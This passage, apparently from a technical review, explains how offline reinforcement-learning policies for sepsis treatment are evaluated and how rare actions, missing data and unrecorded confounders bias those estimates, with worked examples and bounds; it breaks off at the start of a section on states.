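An estimated survival rate is the true rate plus a chance error, and the error tends to be larger when there are fewer patients. Suppose 80% of patients survive on each of ten treatments. Doctors gave five of the treatments to 100 patients each and the other five to 5 patients each. Among the common treatments, the highest observed survival rate will typically be about 85%. The chance that all 5 patients on a given rare treatment survive is 33% (0.8⁵), so the chance that this happens for at least one of the five rare treatments is 86%. A program that picks the treatment with the highest estimate will therefore usually pick a rare one and estimate its survival rate at 100%, when the true rate is 80%.

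In a sequence of decisions, these errors spread from later decisions to earlier ones. The value of a treatment at midnight depends on the values of the states the patient may be in at 4 a.m., and the program calculates those state values by assuming it will again pick the highest-valued treatment. If the 4 a.m. values are too high, the program also overvalues every midnight treatment that leads to those states. It then favours treatments that lead patients to the states with the most inflated values.

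*ICU-Sepsis* compares two versions of its simulation that differ only in whether they admit actions with more than 20 examples or more than 5. With the lower threshold, the best policy's survival rate rose from 88% to 96%, compared with 77% among the real patients, and its average stay was 24.8 four-hour steps, compared with 13.3 in the data. The paper suggests that the policy may exploit rare actions that happened to turn out well. It tests this by removing actions at random and scoring the policies again. Results varied more in the version with the lower threshold, as expected if its best policy depends on a few lucky actions. The long stays also fit this explanation. For example, if an action has six recorded recipients and none died in the next four hours, the simulation gives it no immediate risk of death, so a policy loses nothing by repeating it.

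Missing data can also lead a program to favour withholding treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the record had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, a treatment after which 40% survive has a value of −20. If the program starts every action at a value of zero and has no data to revise the value of withholding treatment, it will rate withholding treatment higher. A neural network can reach the same recommendation by extending a pattern from mild cases to severe ones, since untreated patients in the record are mostly mild cases who survived. Gaps in the record could therefore produce the undertreatment that Jeter and colleagues feared from the AI Clinician, which is a good reason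 for its limit on rare actions.

### Model-based estimates, Q-values and fitted Q-evaluation

Researchers have three common ways to estimate a policy's value without reweighting patients, and all three require predicting the outcomes of treatments that are missing from the record.

Model-based evaluation estimates how patients move between states, then calculates or simulates what would happen under the new policy. The AI Clinician estimated these moves by counting how often each one occurred. Estimates for a rare treatment come from a handful of patients, and estimates for a treatment nobody received come from a rule the researchers chose or from a neural network's generalisation. Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so an early error can take a simulated patient into states that real patients would not have reached.

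A model can pass a demanding test and still be wrong about rare treatments. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million stays with the AI Clinician's model. The predicted mortality was 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%, and the predicted average stay was 14.51 steps, against an actual 14.42. But the simulated patients were treated according to the doctors' own policy, so common treatments dominated the result. The test shows that the model reproduces outcomes under ordinary practice, but the model has had no comparable check where a learned policy departs from that practice.

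Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to expose a model's optimism. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and the reward arrives after $T$ steps, the value is roughly

$$V \approx \gamma^{T}\,\big[100(1-m)-100m\big]$$

In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, the discount factor was 0.95 and the average stay was 13 steps, so even a policy without deaths would score only about 51 (100 × 0.95¹³), well short of the 70 that their model predicted. A score of 70 without any deaths would require an average stay of about 7 steps, since 0.95⁷ is about 0.7 (the paper gives fewer than 6). Variation in the length of stay raises the maximum a little, but not enough. If half the patients stayed for 6 steps and half for 20, a policy without deaths would score 55. Any study that reports a discounted value could include this check, which takes very little work.

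The other two methods work with Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ now and is treated according to some policy afterwards. Many programs learn Q-values while searching for the best policy. For each recorded step, they adjust $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The quickest way to estimate the finished policy's value is to read it off these same Q-values. That is *direct Q-evaluation*, and it repeats the mistake in the example of the ten treatments: the program picks an action partly because its estimate is too high, and then researchers report that estimate as the result.

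*Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a separate model after the policy is fixed. It starts with a value of zero everywhere, computes a target for every recorded step, fits the model to those targets, and repeats. The target is

$$y = r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

Each round carries information about the outcome back by one step, so a stay of 13 decisions needs about 13 rounds. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for patients' first states and the actions the policy would choose in them.

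The sum replaces the maximum, so the new model's errors no longer determine which action it scores. If the policy chose a rare treatment because the few patients who received it in the training data happened to do well, a model fitted to different patients would repeat that overestimate only by chance. But the sum still includes treatments that nobody received in state $s'$. Suppose the true value of such a treatment is 20 and the model predicts 60. No recorded outcome corrects this prediction, which enters the targets for every earlier step that leads to $s'$. Fitted Q-evaluation therefore removes the bias from maximising but still has to extrapolate. It also assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the policy's true values.

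Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the methods on a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. They trained 96 policies with different settings on 10,000 simulated stays, then used each method to rank the policies on another 10,000. They measured how well each ranking agreed with the true one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

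| Method | Agreement with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Model-based evaluation | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |
| Direct Q-evaluation | below 0.3 |

A method can rank policies well and still get their values wrong. The model-based estimates ranked the policies fairly well but were close to zero for almost all of them. The policy with the highest estimate was sometimes a poor choice, but the top five by any of the first four methods nearly always included one close to the best policy. This supports using the estimates to shortlist policies.

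The simulation made evaluation much easier than a hospital record would. Its doctors chose among eight treatments completely at random, so every treatment had plenty of examples in the common states. When Tang and Wiens replaced them with doctors who nearly always gave the best treatment, the estimates generally led to somewhat worse choices. The score of 0.89 shows how well fitted Q-evaluation can do when each treatment is well represented in the data, not how accurate it is for patients whose doctors almost all did the same thing.

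On real records, researchers can compare the methods only with each other, because the true values are unknown. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the study of drug treatment after stroke, compared them over about 450 training runs. Direct Q-evaluation gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. The final version of the study's model had only two decisions per patient, so direct Q-values can be far off even without a long chain of decisions. The true overestimate was larger than these ratios if fitted Q-evaluation was also too high, and smaller if it was too low. The paper calls fitted Q-evaluation the "least problematic" method for these data and says that it can't rule out a failure of realizability.

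The study also fairly criticizes the AI Clinician paper for not reporting fitted Q-evaluation. But the factor of 5 to 131 doesn't apply to the AI Clinician's published estimate, because that estimate came from weighted importance sampling.

### Bounds when the data are missing

Most of the treatment effects in the ICU-Sepsis simulation are invented. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, counted 17,825 combinations of state and action in the current version. Only 2,238 of them, or about three treatments per state, have support in the data. The simulation must still produce an outcome when a policy picks one of the other 15,587.

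By default the software uses the *mean rule*, under which an unsupported treatment has the average effect of the supported ones in that state. For example, if a state has two supported treatments, and 30% of patients improve after one and 50% after the other, then 40% improve after each of the 23 unsupported treatments. The software also offers a *terminate rule*, under which the patient dies after any unsupported treatment. The simulation's creators argue against this rule because it would reward programs mainly for learning which treatments to avoid. In their view an unsupported treatment is unavailable, and the mean rule replaces it with a random choice among the available ones.

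The choice of rule can determine the result. Survival earns a reward of 1 and death 0, so a policy's value is its survival rate. A policy that picks treatments at random has a value of 0.780 under the mean rule and 0.008 under the terminate rule, while the doctors' policy has values of 0.782 and 0.416. The mean rule helps explain why random treatment ties with the doctors in the default simulation, because 86% of the random policy's choices lack support and the rule scores each of them as if it were an ordinary treatment.

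Alif and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true value lies between the two results:

$$J_{\text{term}}(\pi)\;\le\;J_{\text{true}}(\pi)\;\le\;J_{\text{mean}}(\pi)$$

Here $J$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under each rule and under the unknown truth. The proof treats the effects of the supported treatments as known. Any difference between two versions of the simulation must then come from the unsupported ones:

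$$J_{P}(\pi)-J_{P'}(\pi)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\sum_{a\ \text{unsupported}}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P'(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,U(s')$$

$P$ and $P'$ are the two versions' probabilities of moving to state $s'$. $\mu(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in version $P'$, and $U(s')$ is the chance of survival from $s'$ in version $P$. For the lower bound, $P$ is the truth and $P'$ is the terminate rule. Every term then compares a true chance of survival with certain death, so none can be negative. This requires no assumption about the unsupported treatments.

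For the upper bound, let $P$ be the mean rule and $P'$ the truth. The terms are non-negative only if there is *no hidden benefit*, meaning that giving an unsupported treatment once and then following the policy is no better than the average supported treatment in that state. We can't confirm this from the data because too few patients received the unsupported treatment.

For example, a policy that makes one decision per patient might give 80% of patients a supported treatment with 80% survival, and the other 20% an unsupported treatment. If everyone in the second group dies, overall survival is 64%, which is the lower bound. If they survive at the same rate as the first group, it is 80%, which is the upper bound under the assumption of no hidden benefit. Without that assumption, everyone in the second group could survive, so the upper bound rises to 84%.

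For four policies in the simulation, Alif and colleagues report these figures:

| Policy | Stays with at least one unsupported treatment | Terminate rule | Mean rule | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A learned policy (batch-constrained Q-learning) | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Doctors | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
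| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Researchers can check only the doctors' row against real outcomes. About 77% of the patients in the record survived, so the terminate rule's 42% is far too low. Nearly half of the simulated stays under the doctors' policy include a treatment that was rare for the patient's state, and most such treatments can't have been fatal. The lower bound is therefore a worst case and a poor estimate of the actual survival rate. A new policy has no such record of outcomes, and the interval may be all that the data support.

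One policy certainly beats another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Alif and colleagues trained 50 policies on each of 50 simulated datasets and compared them in pairs. They could settle 53.5% of the comparisons without the assumption of no hidden benefit. Nearly all of these were between two policies that never used an unsupported treatment, so the choice of rule made no difference. When at least one policy sometimes used an unsupported treatment, they could settle only 6.6% without the assumption and 46.3% with it.

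Even small violations matter. If rare treatments provide a tenth of the largest hidden benefit that is arithmetically possible, the share falls from 46.3% to 24.9%. For the learned policy in the table, that tenth would add only 0.4 percentage points of survival. In another comparison, the mean rule ranks this policy third of the 19, but the policy's lower bound is too low to show that it beats any of the others, including random treatment.

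The theorem assumes that the effects of supported treatments are known, but hospitals can only estimate them. Alif and colleagues used a sepsis simulator to measure how often estimation leads to errors. None of 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong when they used the true effects of the supported treatments, but 10.6% were wrong when they estimated those effects from 2,000 to 10,000 simulated stays. Most errors were in comparisons between policies that used only supported treatments.

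In one setting, with 2,000 stays and a threshold of 5 examples, five methods appeared to beat a sixth, with average estimated values of 0.444 to 0.453 against 0.440. Their true values were 0.364 to 0.422, against 0.431 for the sixth. All 89 of the settled comparisons in their favour were wrong. Each of the five methods had searched for a policy that scored well under estimated effects, and so selected errors that happened to raise its score. The same thing happens with rare treatments, but here it happened within the support. Confidence bounds that allow for every estimation error at once covered 94% of the possible range of values and settled none of the comparisons.

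### Staying close to recorded practice

Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting policies to treatments that doctors actually gave, and suggest using the data to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". The AI Clinician followed the first recommendation, which is why Komorowski and colleagues can say in its defence that in 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action.

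This limit makes extreme recommendations less likely, but 5% can still be few patients. With about 13,700 patients in each training set and 14 steps per patient, an average state contains about 260 four-hour summaries, and 5% of those is 13. If 80% of 13 patients survive, the margin of error is about ±22 percentage points. In the other 237 states, the recommended action was even rarer. The limit removes some treatments whose estimates are high by chance, but the program still picks the highest estimate among the rest.

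The limit also excludes good treatments that doctors underuse. Alif and colleagues simulated doctors who rarely gave vasopressors even when the drugs would have helped. On a scale from −1 to +1, the best possible policy had a value of 0.437, and the best policy within the support fell short by 0.117. When the simulated doctors withheld antibiotics instead, the gap was 0.499. The default version of ICU-Sepsis can't show such a loss, because under the mean rule any policy that uses unsupported treatments has the same value as some policy that doesn't.

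Conservative learning methods discourage rare actions during training and don't always forbid them. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty that lowers the predicted values of all actions and raises those of the recorded ones, so a rare action needs strong evidence to come out on top. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers only actions that a model of the doctors' behaviour rates as likely enough. Implicit Q-learning avoids the maximum over all actions and instead estimates a high but achievable value from the recorded ones. It does this with an asymmetric penalty on its prediction errors $z$:

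$$L_\tau(z)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[z<0]\big|\,z^2$$

The error $z$ is positive when the prediction is too low, and $\mathbf{1}[z<0]$ is 1 when $z$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau$ at 0.8, the loss is four times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. The prediction therefore falls near the upper end of the values of treatments that doctors actually gave.

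These methods mostly keep policies close to the recorded treatments. In the tests by Alif and colleagues on ICU-Sepsis, implicit Q-learning chose unsupported treatments in 0.3% of decisions, conservative Q-learning in 0.7% and batch-constrained Q-learning in 3.4%, compared with 12.1% for the doctors' policy. But the estimated gains are small. Under the mean rule, the three policies have survival rates of 78.5% to 80.2%, against 78.2% for the doctors. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* tested five families of methods, including these three, and none showed an improvement over doctors when all used the same reward.

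Policies that stay close to what doctors did would be expected to show small gains, and these may be more credible than large ones. But researchers have to choose the strength of the penalty on rare treatments, and they can't test different strengths on patients. Conservative methods also rely on the estimated effects of common treatments, and the penalty doesn't correct the estimate for a common treatment that looks good because doctors gave it to healthier patients.

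In Pei and colleagues' system, a language model that imitates doctors proposes eight treatments, possibly with repeats, and a model of long-term outcomes, called the critic, picks the one with the highest value. The critic makes two predictions for each treatment. Where possible, the system drops candidates whose two predictions differ by more than they do for most recorded treatments. A large difference can be a sign of extrapolation, but two predictions learned from the same data can also agree and both be wrong.

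Drawing eight candidates makes the critic's top-ranked treatment much more likely to be chosen than it was under imitation. If the language model gives a treatment probability $p$ and the critic ranks it first, the system chooses it with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. A treatment with a 1% probability rises to about 8%, and one with 5% rises to 34%. The system can't choose a treatment that the language model gives zero probability, but the model can give some probability to treatments that no doctor in the record chose for a similar patient. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that imitating doctors doesn't guarantee that the record contains enough examples of the selected treatment.

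They also tested the critic alone by selecting the treatment it valued highest out of all 25. The importance ratios then hit their cap in 91.8% of decisions, compared with 47% to 48% when the critic chose among eight proposals. Some of this difference is automatic, because a policy that always picks one treatment gives every other treatment a probability of zero, so each disagreement with the doctors hits the cap. Still, the critic was trained with a form of implicit Q-learning, a cautious method, and its highest-valued treatment was usually not the one the doctors had given. Cautious training doesn't keep a policy close to the recorded treatments if the policy can then pick whichever treatment has the highest predicted value.

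Fitted Q-evaluation gave the combined system a value of 0.685 and the doctors 0.567, an improvement of 0.118. The doctors' figure can be checked against real outcomes. Of the 500 test patients, 15.2% died, which implies a value of about 0.64, given the study's discount factor and stays of about ten steps. Fitted Q-evaluation was therefore about 0.07 too low for the doctors' policy, which had the most data. If it is too low by the same amount for the combined system, the errors cancel and the estimated improvement is correct, but there are no recorded outcomes for the combined system to check this against.

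## Information that clinicians had and the record lacks

The estimate of a treatment's effect can be badly wrong even when the treatment has plenty of support and the estimate rests on thousands of patients. Doctors choose treatments partly on what they see and hear at the bedside, such as a patient's colour, breathing or confusion. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that electronic records usually leave out such observations. Many emergency patients also have no earlier file at the hospital, so the record may not mention their existing illnesses.

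An *unobserved confounder* is a factor missing from the record that influenced both the action and the outcome. Unrecorded frailty is a confounder if doctors give frail patients less fluid and frail patients die more often. A doctor's preference for vasopressors isn't a confounder if it is connected with survival only through the choice of treatment.

The resulting bias can make a treatment look worse or better than it is. Intensive treatment can look harmful because sicker patients receive more of it, as in the U-shaped plots. Namkoong and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. The patients who get antibiotics promptly are then healthier to begin with, which makes prompt antibiotics look more effective than they are.

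Clinicians may also have used information that is in the hospital's database but that researchers left out of the model's state. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, give the example of a diabetes model whose state consists only of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Kidney function affects both the drugs that guidelines recommend and the patient's later health, so it confounds any estimate from that model.

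### Sequential ignorability

Off-policy evaluation normally rests on an assumption called *sequential ignorability*, which rules out unobserved confounders at every decision:

$$Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\perp\;A_t\;\mid\;H_t\qquad\text{for every } t$$

$Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)$ is the total reward a patient would receive if doctors gave treatments $a_1$ to $a_T$, regardless of what they actually gave. $A_t$ is the action they took at step $t$, $H_t$ is the recorded history up to then, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". (The full definition also covers the patient's later states.) Among patients with the same recorded history, some might have received a vasopressor at midnight and others not. The assumption is that the two groups would have fared equally well on average if doctors had treated them identically from midnight on.

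Most sepsis studies model treatment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the current state has to contain everything relevant from the patient's history. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against treating this modelling choice as proof that confounding has been dealt with. It also warns against relying on agreement between estimators, since they can share an assumption. Importance sampling needs sequential ignorability to estimate treatment probabilities correctly, and fitted Q-evaluation needs it to predict outcomes. If that assumption fails, both can give the same wrong value.

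### An example with hidden severity

In a hypothetical hospital, half the patients are severely ill, but the record doesn't say which half. Doctors treat 90% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. With 2,000 patients, the results are:

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
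| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

Treatment helps both groups. If doctors treated everyone, 77.5% of patients would survive (the average of 60% and 95%), compared with 65% if they treated no one (the average of 40% and 90%). But the record contains only the bottom row, where treatment appears to lower survival by 21.5 percentage points, so a program trained on it would recommend withholding treatment from everybody.

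The usual diagnostics would show no problem. Each action has 1,000 examples, so support is excellent. The estimated probability of treatment is 0.5 and perfectly calibrated, and the effective sample size is 1,000 for either policy. Adding patients would reduce chance error, and could fix missing support if doctors at least sometimes give the rare treatment, but it would not reduce the bias from the unrecorded information. With 1,000 treated patients, the 95% confidence interval for survival under treatment is 63.5% ± 3 points. With 100,000, it is 63.5% ± 0.3 points, which is narrower but still centred on the same biased estimate.

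If the record included severity, importance sampling would give the right answer. Each treated severe patient would represent 1/0.9, or about 1.11 patients, and each treated mild patient would represent 10. The estimated number of survivors would be 540/0.9 + 95 × 10 = 1,550 out of 2,000, or 77.5%.

### A simulator with glucose and diabetes removed

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) tested the effect of missing information in a simple sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient has four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. One in five patients has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At each step, doctors can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. A patient goes home (reward +1) once all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped, and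 dies (reward −1) if three or more are abnormal.

Oberst and Sontag simulated doctors who could see everything about their patients and followed the best policy for the simulator, except for a random alternative 5% of the time. They recorded 1,000 of these patients, removed glucose and diabetes from the record, and learned a new policy from what remained. Weighted importance sampling and a model-based estimate both gave the new policy a higher estimated reward than the doctors' policy. But when Oberst and Sontag ran the new policy on 1,000 fresh simulated patients, its average reward was lower than the doctors'.

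The policy's main flaw was stopping treatment too early. In the record, patients whose heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen were normal usually went home when doctors stopped treating them. The doctors had stopped because glucose was normal too, but the program didn't have that information. It learned that stopping treatment leads to discharge, and it would have stopped treating one patient whose glucose was dangerously low.

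The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of confounding, because Oberst and Sontag expected the small record of 1,000 patients to hurt the policy too. They did rule out the simplest form of missing support by having their model treat any action never recorded in a state as fatal and confirming that the policy never chose one. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) reuses the simulator with diabetes hidden. Estimates that ignored the confounding were again inaccurate, and much more so for diabetic patients, since the model mostly reflects the 80% of patients who don't have diabetes.

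Oberst and Sontag propose finding the patients whose predicted outcomes under the new policy differ most from what actually happened. For each recorded patient, they simulated the new policy while keeping chance events as similar as possible to those that occurred. In about 10% of cases, the patient had died but went home in the simulation. They suggest that doctors read these patients' charts, which may contain information the dataset lacks. This check takes little work, but it can only recover information that somebody wrote down.

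### Bounds on the effect of a hidden factor

Sensitivity analysis starts from a guess about how strongly a hidden factor could have influenced treatment, and calculates the range of values compatible with that guess and the data. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, express the guess as a number $\Gamma$ of at least 1:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)}\;\le\;\Gamma$$

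The numerator is the odds that doctors choose action $a$ when they know the hidden factor $u$, and the denominator is the odds estimated from the record. In the severity example, the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1. The true odds are 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so $\Gamma$ is 9. Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds in the two hidden groups with each other, which gives a $\Gamma$ of 81 for the same example. Values of $\Gamma$ from the two scales are therefore not comparable.

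With Kallus and Zhou's $\Gamma$ at 9, each treated patient's true probability of treatment was between 0.1 and 0.9, so each may represent anywhere from 1.11 to 10 patients. Together, the 1,000 treated patients must represent all 2,000. To find the lowest possible survival if everyone were treated, we give the 635 survivors the minimum weight. They then represent 706 patients, and the 365 who died represent the other 1,294, so survival is 35.3%. Giving the minimum weight to those who died yields the highest possible figure, 79.7%. The same calculation for other values of $\Gamma$ gives:

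| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden factor) | 63.5% | 85% |
| 2 | 47.6% to 72.6% | 77.5% to 88.8% |
| 9 | 35.3% to 79.7% | 47.2% to 91.7% |
| No limit | 31.8% to 81.8% | 42.5% to 92.5% |
| True value | 77.5% | 65% |

With $\Gamma$ at 2, withholding treatment still looks better in the worst case, and both ranges miss the true values. The ranges begin to overlap at about 2.4. At 9 they contain the true values but are hardly narrower than with no assumption at all. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes an estimate as trustworthy despite confounding when the range is narrow. That is true only if the assumed $\Gamma$ is large enough, which we can't determine from the data.

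### Many decisions

Even weak confounding can cause large errors when a hospital stay involves many treatment decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give a toy example in which treatment has no effect and survival depends entirely on a hidden trait that half the patients have. Suppose that at each decision doctors treat 59% of patients with the trait and 41% of those without it ($\Gamma = 2$ on the paper's scale of confounding strength). After one decision, 59% of treated patients survive, compared with 41% of untreated patients. After 13 decisions, about 99% of the patients treated every time survive, compared with about 1% of those never treated. The true survival rate is 50% whether doctors always treat or never treat, and no number of additional patients would correct the error.

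The example is extreme because the trait never affects the recorded state. Hidden severity in a real patient would soon affect blood pressure or laboratory results, so the record would capture part of it. But the example shows why the bias can grow exponentially, because each further treatment makes it more likely that the patient has the trait.

The bounds also widen with each treatment. If the probability of each of a patient's 13 treatments, estimated from the record, is 0.7 and Kallus and Zhou's $\Gamma$ is 2, the highest possible importance weight for the whole stay is about 250 times the lowest. Kallus and Zhou warn that bounds built by multiplying the uncertainty at each step may be too wide to be useful. Narrower bounds require restrictions on the hidden factor.

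Namkoong and colleagues assume that the unrecorded information affects only one decision, at a known time. They tested their bounds in Oberst and Sontag's simulator, with stays of up to five steps, by letting a hidden factor influence whether patients received antibiotics on arrival. They compared two policies that differed only in this decision. The true $\Gamma$, the most that the hidden factor could multiply the odds of treatment, was 5, and the bounds showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each reward by $\Gamma$, stopped separating the policies at 1.75. It is wider because it leaves out the requirement that the treated patients must together represent everyone.

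It is plausible that only one decision is confounded when a doctor makes an initial judgement and the team then follows a protocol based on recorded measurements. This is much less plausible for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust repeatedly after examining the patient. The method of Namkoong and colleagues also reweights patients by importance sampling, so it has the same problem of small effective samples. They report that estimation becomes difficult beyond about ten steps.

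Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every decision but assume that past treatment doesn't influence the hidden factor. That factor could be a fixed trait, such as the patient's social circumstances, or something that changes independently at each step. Their method uses the long-run share of time spent in each state instead of multiplying ratios. In a small simulated random walk, their bounds contained the true value once $\Gamma$ was 3. The method suits processes that continue indefinitely, but a sepsis patient dies or goes home, often within days. Earlier treatment also affects how severe the illness is, so the assumption fails if severity is the hidden factor.

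Bruns-Smith and Zhou adapted the approach to stays of limited length and applied it to sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Their hidden factor must be *memoryless*, meaning that once the current recorded state is known, the factor's past values and past treatments provide no further information about its current value. This excludes fixed traits that the state doesn't capture. They show that, under certain conditions, hidden factors are memoryless if the recorded states form a Markov process, which researchers can at least partly test using the data. In MIMIC-III, adding the two previous states to the current one improved predictions at many time steps, but adding a third and fourth showed no clear benefit, so they used the current state and the previous two.

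To choose a plausible $\Gamma$, they removed recorded variables one at a time and measured how much the estimated odds of treatment changed. The odds changed by a factor of 1.42 at the 90th percentile and 2.48 at the 99th. These values are a sensible starting point but may be too low. Other recorded variables that are correlated with the removed one partly make up for its absence, but a doctor's impression of the patient may have no such substitute. In the example above, hidden severity has a $\Gamma$ of 9.

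The recommended treatments shifted from no treatment or fluid alone towards vasopressors as the assumed confounding increased. The AI Clinician also recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, but it learned from the same database, so the agreement is weak evidence. Bruns-Smith and Zhou say their case study isn't a medical analysis.

Planning for the worst case can reduce the damage but still fall far short of the best policy. In one simulation, always giving a moderate treatment had a value of 0. Ordinary offline learning settled on an aggressive treatment with a value of −2.34, and the versions that planned for the worst case scored between −2.01 and −1.57. The hidden factor in this simulation tended to persist from step to step, which violates the memoryless assumption. Hidden factors in hospitals would probably violate it too.

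### How much recorded treatments help prediction

If differences in treatment affect patients, knowing the treatment should help predict what happens next. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested this on 33,779 patients from two intensive care databases. They trained neural networks to predict the change in three measures of severity over the next 6, 12 and 18 hours, with and without the doses of fluid and vasopressor given in that time. The doses barely improved the predictions. Even shuffling the doses among patients changed the error by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

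One suggested explanation is that doctors may not vary treatment enough to produce measurable differences in outcome. Doses did vary, since a separate model predicted them poorly from the patients' states, but different doses may have had similar effects. Unrecorded differences between patients may have mattered more than treatment, or the networks may have failed to use the doses.

Confounding could produce the same result even if treatment works. Suppose the doctors in the severity example treated 65% of severe patients and 35% of mild ones. Survival would be about 72% among both the treated and the untreated, so knowing the treatment wouldn't help to predict survival. But treating everyone would save 12.5 more patients in every hundred than treating no one. The study by Park and colleagues therefore suggests that any effect of treatment is faint in these records, and so easier for an unrecorded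 factor to hide or reverse, but it doesn't show that treatment has little effect.

### What the alternatives assume instead

Recording more is the most direct reply. Sequential ignorability then only has to hold given the fuller record, which is more plausible but still impossible to confirm. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, consider records that include variables a deployed program can't use, perhaps for legal reasons or because nobody will collect them in time. They show that researchers should still use these variables for evaluation. The policy's own probabilities depend only on what it will be able to see, but the doctors' probabilities must depend on everything that influenced them:

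$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid \text{history available to the program})}{\pi_b(a_t\mid \text{full recorded history})}$$

In the severity example, estimated survival under a policy of treating everyone is 77.5% if the evaluation uses severity and 63.5% if it doesn't, even though the policy doesn't depend on severity.

Adding variables to the record reduces support. Once the record includes severity, only 100 treated patients represent all the mild ones, and the effective sample size for evaluating a policy of treating everyone falls from 1,000 to 360. A variable that explains doctors' choices almost perfectly would remove the confounding but leave hardly any comparable patients who received different treatments. More variables also don't help with confounding carried by the reward itself, which *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* treats as a separate problem.

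Proxies are recorded variables that reflect the hidden factor without measuring it fully. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses them to correct a model's predicted rewards. This method doesn't assume that nothing is hidden, but it does require the proxies to satisfy an invertibility condition, which roughly means that different hidden conditions must produce distinguishable patterns in the proxies. Suppose a test is positive in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. If 50% of a group test positive, half the group must be severe, and a one-point error in the 50% figure changes this estimate by less than two points. If the rates are 52% and 48%, the condition still holds, but the same error changes the estimate by 25 points.

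Researchers don't know these rates either and have to infer them from several proxies. Bruns-Smith and Zhou call the corresponding assumptions unverifiable. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos's method also leaves some of the confounding, because it corrects the rewards but estimates the moves between states from the recorded behaviour. In sepsis studies the only reward comes at the end of the stay, so the estimates of those moves would probably introduce much of the bias.

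An instrument is something that changes the treatment but is unrelated to the hidden factor and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The doctor on duty might be one, if some doctors start vasopressors earlier than others and patients arrive regardless of the rota. Comparing patients across shifts would then resemble an experiment. The comparison fails if senior doctors get the sickest patients, or if doctors who favour early vasopressors also use ventilation differently. Evaluating a sequence of decisions requires an instrument that affects each one, and the result applies mainly to patients whose treatment depended on who was on duty.

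Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that more data, memory and computing power can't settle such questions without knowledge of what causes what. Researchers can sometimes supply that knowledge as explicit assumptions about which variables influence which. They can also combine old records with new experiments in which the program or a randomised protocol chooses the treatment, so no hidden factor can influence the choice. Even then, taking the old records at face value can do harm. In a simulation by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, a program that started from confounded records before learning by trial and error lost more than ten times as much reward as one that started with no records. A program that used the records only to set cautious upper limits on each action's value lost less than half as much as the one without records.

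## How records are cut into states, actions and time steps

Even if a hospital recorded everything its doctors knew, researchers would still have to turn the record into states, actions and time steps. The record is a list of timestamped measurements and doses, with nothing to mark where one decision ends and the next begins. Researchers choose those boundaries themselves, and a program can recommend quite different treatments depending on their choice.

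### States

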